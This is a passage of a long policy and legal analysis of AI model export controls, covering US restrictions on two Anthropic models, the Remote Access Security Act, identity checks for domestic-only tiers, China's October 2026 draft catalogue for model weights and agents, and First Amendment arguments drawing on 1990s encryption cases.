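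Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, re-export and transfer (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). Four senators had introduced their own version a month before the House vote (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

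Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over cloud services and suggests that it could also affect how BIS treats AI models.

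#### The government's arguments

One argument is that the model's answers are the export. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for someone in Madrid, controlled information might have left the United States even though the model had not. Rozenshtein thinks this argument can be made because the regulations define technology so broadly. Just Security notes that leading models can probably generate technical information already subject to export controls.

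This approach avoids the question of release, since the user receives the answer. But it fits the June letter badly. Lutnick restricted the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help people develop or use. Most answers are ordinary text, such as recipes and contract summaries. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, and Rozenshtein points out that this was the fact in dispute.

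The government could also argue that access gradually gives away part of the technology because it makes distillation possible, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. *Harvard Law Review* replies with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, work out the source code from it. It would be strange for the rule to count the mere possibility of distillation but not that of reverse engineering.

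The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. But a foreign user of a hosted model does not receive even the object code. The distillation argument also applies much better to an account that sends millions of systematic questions than to a person who sends ten.

The government's best precedent may be BIS's own guidance from 2025. BIS warned that giving someone access to advanced chips for training AI could require a licence if that access might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. Baker McKenzie describes this as an exception to BIS's usual practice of not broadly regulating remote access. The guidance relied on Part 744 of the regulations, which also contains the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited.

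That precedent would support refusing service to a customer with links to Chinese military intelligence, but it gives much less support to requiring a licence for ordinary users in a country like Denmark. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but find no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The other provision, on emerging technologies, isn't limited to particular countries, but Lutnick would still have needed to show that using a hosted model counts as an export.

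The government's case is strongest for staff who can access the model's weights directly. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology. Showing them to a foreign researcher in California looks like an ordinary deemed export. This argument would cover some of Anthropic's employees but almost none of its customers.

#### The exception for public software, and other laws

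Anthropic might have had another defence. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and the company had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. *Harvard Law Review* considers this defence plausible. However, the company's best argument is that using a hosted model releases nothing, and if so, it is hard to see how offering the model to the public disseminates the software. A lawyer could still argue both points in the alternative.

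The government might have done better to use the statute behind American sanctions on Russia, which already cover certain cloud services. That statute reaches further than export control in some respects, but it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that worry it and put those models in a temporary control category. Every developer would then know which models were affected, although BIS would still have to establish that remote use is an export.

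Under current law, the government can probably keep foreign staff away from the weights, and it has a fair argument for blocking customers linked to military intelligence. Its authority to bar all foreigners from a hosted model looks weak. That may matter less in practice, because an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, a lawsuit takes months, and few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that authority.

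### What a domestic-only service has to check

A domestic-only tier is easiest to run when it serves a few known institutions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud (US), an Amazon cloud region operated by US citizens (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Public-sector security teams must pass verification before using the model. The region is suitable for work under ITAR, the American rules on defence technology, so many of its customers presumably already have procedures for screening staff.

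A consumer service is much harder to restrict because it has to sort millions of strangers. The usual checks each answer a different question.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where a connection appears to come from | The user's citizenship or immigration status |
| Payment details | The country of the card or bank account | Who uses the service |
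| Passport | Citizenship of the country that issued it | Any other citizenship, or permanent residence in the United States |
| Green card | Permanent residence in the United States | Where the person is when they use the model |
| Company registration | Where the company is incorporated | The nationality of its employees |
| Employer's declaration | That the employer accepts responsibility for checking its staff | That its records are complete and correct |

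A provider could combine several of these, for example by requiring a passport or green card at registration and checking the location of each connection. It still would not know whether the person using an account was the one who had registered it. Repeated identity checks would reduce this uncertainty but make the service less convenient and less private. They would also be impractical for software that sends requests automatically.

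Anthropic's current cybersecurity programme delegates the choice of who gets a seat to each organisation's administrators. The organisation applies once, giving details of itself and the person applying, a description of its security work and a declaration about its security controls. Anthropic offers three levels of access, and individuals can apply only for the one called Defense Access. These checks are meant to establish that an applicant does real security work. To enforce a nationality rule, Anthropic would also need information about everyone with a seat.

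That work would fall largely on customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies after the June order to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of people using AI. A company might have to keep some employees off a tool their colleagues use, and update the list of barred employees as people join, leave or become permanent residents.

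#### Dual nationals

A rule against all foreigners is fairly simple to apply to people with two passports. Someone with American and French citizenship is not a foreign person. Someone with French and Chinese citizenship is a foreign person whichever passport they show, unless they have a protected status in the United States.

A ban on only Chinese and Russian nationals would exclude far fewer harmless people than a ban on everyone abroad, but it would be harder to apply because the provider would need more information about each user. The deemed-export rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the provider would need to know when the French-Chinese user acquired each one. A single passport doesn't show that, so the provider would have to ask for the user's history and, in many cases, take their word for it.

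#### Foreign staff

Barring a developer's foreign employees raises a separate problem because they may work on the model itself. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the models they had helped build. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out researchers the company needed to fix the problem that had worried the government. In the longer term, such a control could also make it harder for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

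A developer can limit the damage by separating different kinds of access. Many employees only need to send requests to a model, while a few need to handle its weights or change its safeguards. If the government treats these as different activities, a company can tightly restrict access to the weights without cutting other employees off from the model. The June letter did not distinguish between them, and the second letter dealt with the problem by exempting all of Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

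#### Subsidiaries and contractors

Where a company is incorporated can matter more than who owns it. An American bank's subsidiary incorporated in Britain is a foreign person, even if most of its staff are American. A Japanese carmaker's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person, although its Japanese engineers may be. A provider can look up a company's registration fairly easily, but it also needs to know which legal entity holds the account and where the account's users work.

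The exemption of 26 June left some of these questions to interpretation. Lutnick said it covered the approved organisations and their foreign employees, but it was unclear whether this included contractors, who often do security work, or foreign subsidiaries that were not themselves on the list. A government that wants a tier to work across a multinational company needs to say which entities and kinds of worker it covers.

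#### Cloud providers and resellers

Many customers buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or through a software company that has built Claude into its own product, rather than from Anthropic. The seller usually knows the most about the buyer, while Anthropic may see little more than the seller's account. If an American company builds a translation service on Fable 5 and sells it in Spain, the requests may reach Anthropic from an American account.

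A domestic-only rule therefore has to make someone responsible at each step. The developer can require the cloud company to verify its customers, and the cloud company can require resellers to verify theirs. These contracts establish who is liable if a foreign user gets through, but each seller still relies on the next one's checks. The developer can instead approve every end customer itself, which gives it better information but makes the model much harder to resell.

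Restrictions are also harder to apply when a company builds the model into a finished product, because a foreign customer might receive a report that Mythos helped to write without ever sending the model a request. If the government restricts only access to the model, the customer may be allowed to receive the report. If it treats the model's answers as controlled technology, the American company that sends the report may need a licence. The provider cannot design its checks properly until the government decides whether it is restricting access or answers.

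## Export licences and domestic-only tiers: China's draft rules for model weights

Chinese officials have so far avoided most of these identity checks. Their draft rules of October 2026 would control where copies of a model go but leave foreigners free to use it online, so nobody would have to check users' nationality. An earlier proposal from Chinese legal experts went much further.

### The tier proposal and the ministry's talks

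In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on how to regulate open-source AI. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, and The Straits Times reports that the participants proposed three tiers. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or offered only inside China.

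The top tier would rule out open weights, so a developer could keep a model within China only by hosting it or giving copies to selected Chinese organisations.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* points out that the proposal was one unofficial idea from legal scholars, and that the government had not published any regulation as of July.

In June and early July, the commerce ministry held its own talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The state planning agency also attended. Reuters' sources said the scope was undecided and the limits might apply only to future models. One source described ideas beyond export limits, including restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and making leaks a national security offence.

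Later in July the Financial Times reported on the same consultations. Two people involved said the ministry had discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights and the transfer abroad of key training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Overseas customers would still be able to use the models and services. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on which ministry led the talks and which companies took part. They also suggest that, three months before the draft appeared, officials were considering separate rules for using a model and for copying it.

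Chinese leaders were publicly promoting openness, and President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) warned against treating this as a final decision, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) said that leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but it doubted that the consensus for open weights was as durable as they believed.

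The October draft bears out Webster's caution. It keeps open release possible, but brings the strongest new models into a licensing system.

### Announcement No. 48

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The draft rules would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

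The restricted AI technologies include the most advanced large models and some technology for designing AI chips and linking them into large clusters. The bans cover automated malicious code and certain models and agents tied to sensitive data or state use.

Each catalogue entry has a code that gives the year of the announcement, the industry and a sequence number, followed by J for prohibited or X for restricted. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains this format in its translation of the catalogue as it stood in July 2025. The restricted entry for AI agents, 266505X, is therefore the fifth entry from 2026 under industry 65, which covers software and information technology services.

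An ordinary licence for a restricted technology requires two applications under the technology trade regulations that the ministries cite. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, which officials have 30 working days to grant or refuse. It may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign customer without this letter. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. The automatic licence would spare a company most of this wait, which matters because a model can lose its lead within months.

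#### The registration duty

The proposed list has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, but the announcement also set a registration requirement that took effect immediately, on 16 October. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the commerce ministry's website. The requirement covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and deals that put the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice.

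The exporter reports its identity, the recipient and the recipient's country, the intended use, and the value of the deal. It has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to CCTV News. The rules also cover exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics noted this immediate effect but said that in most cases export control does not mean an export ban, China Money Network reports.

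Registration requires companies to inform the government, but the announcement describes no approval step. A company might still hesitate to go ahead if an official called with concerns. The ministry said it wanted to gauge demand for these exports and guard against risks.

The public could comment on the proposed list until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the ministries had not issued a final catalogue, and EconoTimes still called the controls a draft a week later. The announcement sets no date for the final version, and the registration duty lasts until that version takes effect.

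### Which large models would need a licence

Size is only one of the draft's tests for a large model. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, lists three, any one of which is enough:

- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- abilities that rank among the top ten in the world.

The same three numbers appear in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the 2-trillion figure.

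Compute and size are fairly easy for a developer to check. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that has 1.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for any one token, and the training text runs to 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
= 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13)
= 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the limit. Reaching 10^26 would take about 417 billion active parameters with the same text, or about 333 trillion tokens with the same number of active parameters. The model also has fewer than 2 trillion parameters in total, so it is below both numerical limits, but it would still need a licence if it ranked eighth in the world.

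The rule of thumb leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Developers now use a lot of computing power for this, so a model well below the limit after its first round of training could get closer to it later, depending on what officials count.

The rank test makes the rules harder to evade. A laboratory could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, or use distillation to get strong results from less training, but it could not easily stay out of the top ten without making a worse model. Rank is also a better measure of capability, which is presumably what the government cares about, since a large model can be mediocre.

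A test based on rankings is much harder to apply, though. Public rankings disagree, partly because some measure programming and others measure which answers people prefer. A ranking might count three versions of one American model as three entries or as one. Most rankings also include a model only after its release, but a company needs to know before then whether to apply for a licence. And a Chinese model in tenth place could become exportable without a licence because an American company released a better one.

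The numerical limits have the opposite problem because they are fixed. A model with 2 trillion parameters will meet the size test even when it is badly out of date, unless the ministries take it off the list. They have promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced but have given no timetable, so companies can't plan around the promise. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that they now mainly wanted to know whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

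荣 applies the tests to four well-known models.

| Model | Test it meets | Are its weights public? | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size | Yes, in its open version | None on the published weights |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | Yes, in its open version | None on the published weights |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Size | No | Licence before a copy goes abroad |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank; it has 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | None on the published weights |

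Of these models, only ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, would face a real change. The others meet a test for restriction but are exempt because anyone can already download them. The draft would therefore mostly affect closed models and future releases.

### Models trained on sensitive data

A separate set of rules depends on a model's training data. A company could not export a model trained on China's "core data" and would need a licence for one trained on "important data". Yuyuan Tantian says these rules apply regardless of a model's size, so they could cover a small medical model even if it ranked far below the top ten.

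The terms "core data" and "important data" come from Chinese data law. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is broader and covers information that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked, altered or misused it. A detailed map of a power grid might be core data, while a large set of regional health records might be important data. The authorities for each industry decide which category applies.

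A single batch of core data could make a whole model unexportable, and removing what a model has learned from particular text is difficult without retraining it. A developer that wants to sell abroad therefore needs good records of its training text, especially if it works for government customers.

The draft is less consistent about important data. The ministry has promised automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source, and its published answers make no exception for models trained on important data. If there is no exception, a hospital abroad would need an ordinary licence to install such a model, while the developer could publish the same weights worldwide almost at once. The ministries could fix this in the final catalogue by limiting the automatic licence to models that meet only the compute, size or rank tests.

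### Hacking tools and agents

The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Finding flaws has an obvious defensive use, so allowing some exports makes sense. But many general-purpose models can do both, so someone who asks a model to find a flaw can then ask it for code that exploits that flaw.

The draft's effect on models like Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may depend heavily on how officials classify them. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, the American model that had worried Beijing. GLM-5.3's weights have been public since late August, so the draft would not affect them. Z.ai could not publish a similar successor if officials classified it as prohibited malicious-code technology, but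 the model would get an automatic licence if they classified it as an ordinary large model.

The narrower reading seems more likely. A ban on every model that can write an exploit would soon cover most leading Chinese models, which would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's support for open source. Under this reading, however, the rule against malicious code would mainly stop companies from exporting specialised tools, and an attacker abroad could still download a general-purpose model that does much of the same work.

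Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use other software, have their own tests. According to 荣, an agent technology would be restricted if it met any one of these standards:

- Planning: it breaks a task into at least 20 linked steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing up the work and 90 per cent success on the steps.
- Cooperation: at least 60 agents work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent, and agree at least 85 per cent of the time.
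- Tools: it can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 per cent of the time, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

An alternative test covers fast decision-making systems that beat 90 per cent of human players at standard games. An agent that reached the restricted level would become prohibited if its main purpose was work in critical infrastructure, defence or core government affairs.

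These numbers are less exact than they look. An agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks. A system that completes 90 per cent of the steps in booking a trip may complete far fewer in repairing a large program. Without a standard set of tasks, a company could test its agent on easy ones to impress customers and on hard ones to stay below the limit. Twenty steps is also a low threshold for agents that already work for hours on a programming job.

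### Four ways of taking a model abroad

Once a model is on the restricted list, the rules depend on how foreigners get access to it. The ministry's test is whether the technology itself leaves China.

A German company can use a restricted model hosted in Hangzhou online without an export licence, because no copy of the model leaves China. The ministry said this about restricted models and did not mention prohibited ones. Its general test suggests that online access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, would not be an export either, but a cautious company would ask the ministry first.

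A Chinese developer may want to serve German customers from a data centre in Frankfurt because answers arrive faster. The customers' requests would still not be exports, but the developer would first have to move a copy of the weights to Frankfurt, which would be an export.

**Installation on foreign servers.** If a bank in Dubai wanted ERNIE 5.0 on its own machines, Baidu would need an export licence. The government would have the most control in this case. The bank could download and install the public version of Kimi K3 itself.

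The draft rules are less clear about customised models. Suppose a Chinese company starts with the public weights of Kimi K3, trains them further on the bank's documents and delivers the result. The original weights are exempt, but the changes have never been public, and the finished model still has more than 2 trillion parameters. The company would probably be wise to apply for a licence, even though most of what it delivers is already public.

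A developer that moves a restricted model to a data centre it owns and runs overseas could use the automatic licence, presumably because it keeps control of the weights. The wording covers a company's own facilities, so it may not extend to servers rented from an American cloud provider. Smaller developers that can't afford a data centre abroad would then find it harder to run restricted models overseas than Alibaba, which has its own cloud business.

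A developer that publishes the weights of a new restricted model would also get an automatic licence, and weights that are already public would need none. This is the most surprising part of the draft, because open release gives the model to every foreign army as well as to the bank in Dubai. The government has put the lighter procedure on the route that is more likely to give a dangerous user the weights.

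The arrangement fits Beijing's support for open source, and Yuyuan Tantian also makes a safety argument for it. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let many more researchers and governments look for problems and build safety tools.

The claim about costs is right. Outside researchers do find flaws that developers miss, but they would find them after anyone could download the model. The roundtable's proposal dealt with this by requiring a security review before the release of advanced models. An automatic licence granted almost immediately leaves little time for a review, unless the developer has already tested the model or the government is prepared to hold back some applications. The ministry said it would "basically" achieve immediate export, which leaves it a little room to hold some back.

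The system would also be easy to tighten. Developers would already have to file before releasing their strongest models, so the government could move particular models to the ordinary licence without creating a new procedure. The draft would then start to resemble the roundtable's tiers. For now, it would confine a model to China only because of sensitive data or particular uses, not because of the model's general ability alone.

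### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post as saying they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official permission. The Chinese text is closer to saying that they had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. This fits the announcement better, since companies only had to register.

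Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, so the claim rests on an account with close ties to the state. It seems unlikely to be invented, though, because the companies could easily contradict it. The claim also suggests that officials treat an open release as a licence to use Chinese technology abroad, which requires registration. The registration form asks for the recipient and the destination country, which must be awkward to fill in for an open release.

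*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market. But it showed companies that they could comply quickly and keep publishing. The following day, Yuyuan Tantian reported that internet users abroad were urging other Chinese open-source developers to do the same, which suggests Beijing was keen to reassure foreign users.

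Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads by 21 November, according to 谢 (2026), in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态！累计下载量突破100亿次*. Most of these downloads probably came before the draft, so the figure is a better guide to how much the companies would lose from a strict rule than to what has happened since October. The registrations are better evidence that open releases could continue, but they don't show how the ordinary licence would work. That would become clear only if a company such as Baidu asked to install a restricted closed model on a foreign customer's servers.

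### How the American rules differ

The US rule of January 2025 was the closest earlier attempt to control model weights. It added a category, 4E091, to the American export list for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025 the Chinese think tank CCID published a translation of its main parts, *人工智能扩散框架*, hoping to help the relevant Chinese authorities. China's draft of October 2026 uses the same compute threshold as the US rule. Officials may have borrowed the number or chosen a round figure that developers already knew.

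| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet a compute, size, rank or data test |
| A copy for a foreign customer | Licence, with exceptions for companies from the US and certain allies | Licence | Licence |
| Open release | Exempt | Not an issue, as Anthropic kept the weights closed | Automatic licence; public weights exempt |
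| Online use from abroad | Not covered | Licence | Not an export |

For open weights, the Chinese draft is stricter than the American rule was. An American developer could have published a model of any size without telling the Commerce Department, while a Chinese developer would have to file for each new restricted model. One reason is that the strongest American models were closed, so Washington could exempt open ones and still cover the models it most wanted to protect. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so Beijing would learn little about them if it exempted all open releases.

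The two governments also chose standards that shift differently as models improve. The American rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, so improvements in open models anywhere would have freed more closed ones from control. China's top-ten test also shifts, but a model that drops out of the top ten may still be restricted because of its size or the computing power it used.

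Yuyuan Tantian also says that the United States sorts recipients by country and alliance, while China controls the act of exporting technology under objective standards. Its description of the United States fits the January 2025 rule, which favoured American allies, but not the June order, which applied to every country. The Chinese system would not necessarily treat all countries alike, because officials deciding on an ordinary licence would know the destination and could refuse one country what they allowed another.

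The two governments differ most on online access. The Commerce Department claims that providing access to a model is an export, a position Mayer Brown describes as novel. China's commerce ministry has rejected that approach for its own restricted models. Under the draft, a company in Paris could keep using even the strongest restricted Chinese model through an API, whereas in June it lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Chinese developers would keep the revenue, but foreign laboratories could still use the models' answers for distillation.

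## Whether a government may forbid publication: speech law and encryption controls

China's draft would make developers apply for a licence before publishing a restricted model, even if officials almost always grant it. To get the same power, the US government would have to rewrite its export rules and then defend them under the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech.

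Blocking a sale raises much less of a free-speech problem than blocking publication. The government can stop an American developer from selling a copy of its weights to a bank in Dubai without affecting anyone else. An order against publishing the weights also stops Americans from downloading, studying and criticising them, so it looks less like trade regulation and more like stopping a book from being printed. Limiting the order to foreign readers wouldn't remove the problem. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a case about encryption software, Ninth Circuit judges wrote that the government could not plausibly argue that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience raises no First Amendment concerns.

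### The exclusion for published information

American export rules mostly avoid the question by excluding published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is excluded once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download and share therefore needs no licence. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into export law.

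Releases with conditions are harder to classify. A developer that approves each applicant, or forbids recipients to share copies, has probably not published its weights in the regulation's sense. Terms that only limit how people use a model, such as a ban on military work, may not stop it from counting as published, because the regulation concerns restrictions on dissemination.

To require licenses for open releases, BIS would need a control that covers open weights. Its January 2025 rule covered only closed weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's explanation that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left room for the bureau to change its position.

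BIS would also have to add an exception to the exclusion, as it has done twice before. Published encryption software stays under the rules unless it meets certain conditions. Files for making a gun stay under the rules if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception is probably the better template for weights, because it covers files that a machine can use directly and leaves out written descriptions. A similar clause could cover weights that are ready to load onto a server but not the research paper that describes them.

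The encryption rules of the 1990s also defined "export" to include posting software on the internet, unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. BIS might need a similar definition for weights. Without such changes, a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would do little to prevent open release. The government could argue that the letter applied until the upload, but the developer could reply that the exclusion protects uploading to a public site.

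BIS may not be able to do all this without Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support restricting dangerous models but think a general licensing scheme would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it decides major questions.

### Are weights speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, let alone model weights, is speech. Civil-liberties groups have argued for First Amendment protection since before the June order. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor any limits on open models. The digital-rights group EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did.

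*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) relies on two other lines of cases, one on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source and one on companies' right to editorial control. Bartholdi thinks editorial control covers a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.

This argument is mainly about a model's answers, which people can often get without its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that most people use hosted or closed models. But some developers publish weights without offering a hosted service, and some users have data they can't send to one. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model at all. For example, the government could not ban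 a video game even if the machine code on the disc were not itself speech.

Rozenshtein thinks the speech argument fails for the weights themselves. Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, but even a skilled engineer can't read billions of weights and say what they mean. The weights are mainly used to make a computer do something. Almost any object conveys information about itself, so conveying information about the model isn't enough to make weights speech. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that a padlock isn't speech even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

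Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they think it does protect the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss with each other. They compare weights to object code, which machines execute, and say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. In fact the judges expressed no opinion on the question. The case didn't involve any object code, and nobody had given them evidence about how cryptographers used it to express ideas.

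A developer challenging a ban would therefore want that kind of evidence for weights. It could call researchers who study how published models work, or who use the weights to check another laboratory's claims. The government would reply that the great majority of people download weights to run them. The government seems to have the better argument about the weights alone, but its case would be much weaker if it also tried to stop publication of the paper and training code that often come with them.

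### What a licensing scheme would need

A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops speech in advance, rather than punishing the speaker afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

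The government has rarely met that standard. Mark and Scher describe an exception from 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on the order.

If weights are speech, a ban on one particular release could face the same test. The damage might well be irreparable, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It would be harder to show that the damage was direct and immediate, because someone would still have to download the model, decide to misuse it and succeed.

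A licensing scheme is more likely to survive a court challenge, because judges can accept one that strictly limits what officials may do. The Supreme Court set out the main procedural safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case. The encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit reviewed in 1999 fell well short of them.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in 1999 | A possible rule for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy | Named tests, with results that justify refusal |
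| Short deadline | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred a case to the President | The developer may publish if officials miss the deadline |
| Judicial review | None | A quick hearing before a judge |
| Burden of proof | The judges did not need to decide this | Officials must go to court and prove the danger |

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible for the government as well as for developers, since a court could strike down a scheme without those protections if it found that weights are speech. The June letter would have been a poor template because it was open-ended and gave little detail.

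The deadline would be the hardest safeguard to provide. Officials may need weeks to find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and a developer may lose its lead in that time. Testing before the developer applies would help, but the government would depend on developers to cooperate early.

Good procedures would not be enough if the reason for refusing a licence was weak. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a rule aimed at what a model can do than towards one aimed at particular text, such as instructions for making a bioweapon. A rule aimed at text could face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They note that the government can still win on national security grounds. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups,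 without requiring proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States.

Even under the more lenient test, the government would have to show that the harms are real and that its rule will directly and materially reduce them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit quoted this requirement from an earlier Supreme Court decision. The requirement has much the same effect as asking about marginal risk, so an equally capable Chinese model that anyone could download would weaken the government's case.

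### Encryption as a munition

The encryption controls of the 1990s are the best test so far of whether a government can keep software from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department put encryption software on its munitions list, so exporting it required the same kind of permission as exporting weapons. A department official told the court in *Bernstein* that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications.

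Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore had a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in less than 13 days, and a thousand such computers could do it in about 18 minutes. The 128-bit keys in American versions of mass-market software had 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many to try.

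In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email with much longer keys. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in early 1996 without bringing charges. By then, convicting him would not have allowed them to recall the program.

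Supporters of PGP also used a gap in the rules, which covered source code on a disk but not on paper. They published the program's source code as a book, which people abroad could buy and scan. The government later reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but it never banned such books outright.

### The Bernstein and Junger rulings

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code took up less than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he needed one for the source code, for a set of instructions in English and, at first, even for the academic paper.

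Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn a piece of data into a short fingerprint. He showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function, so anyone with Snuffle and an unrestricted hash function could make a restricted product.

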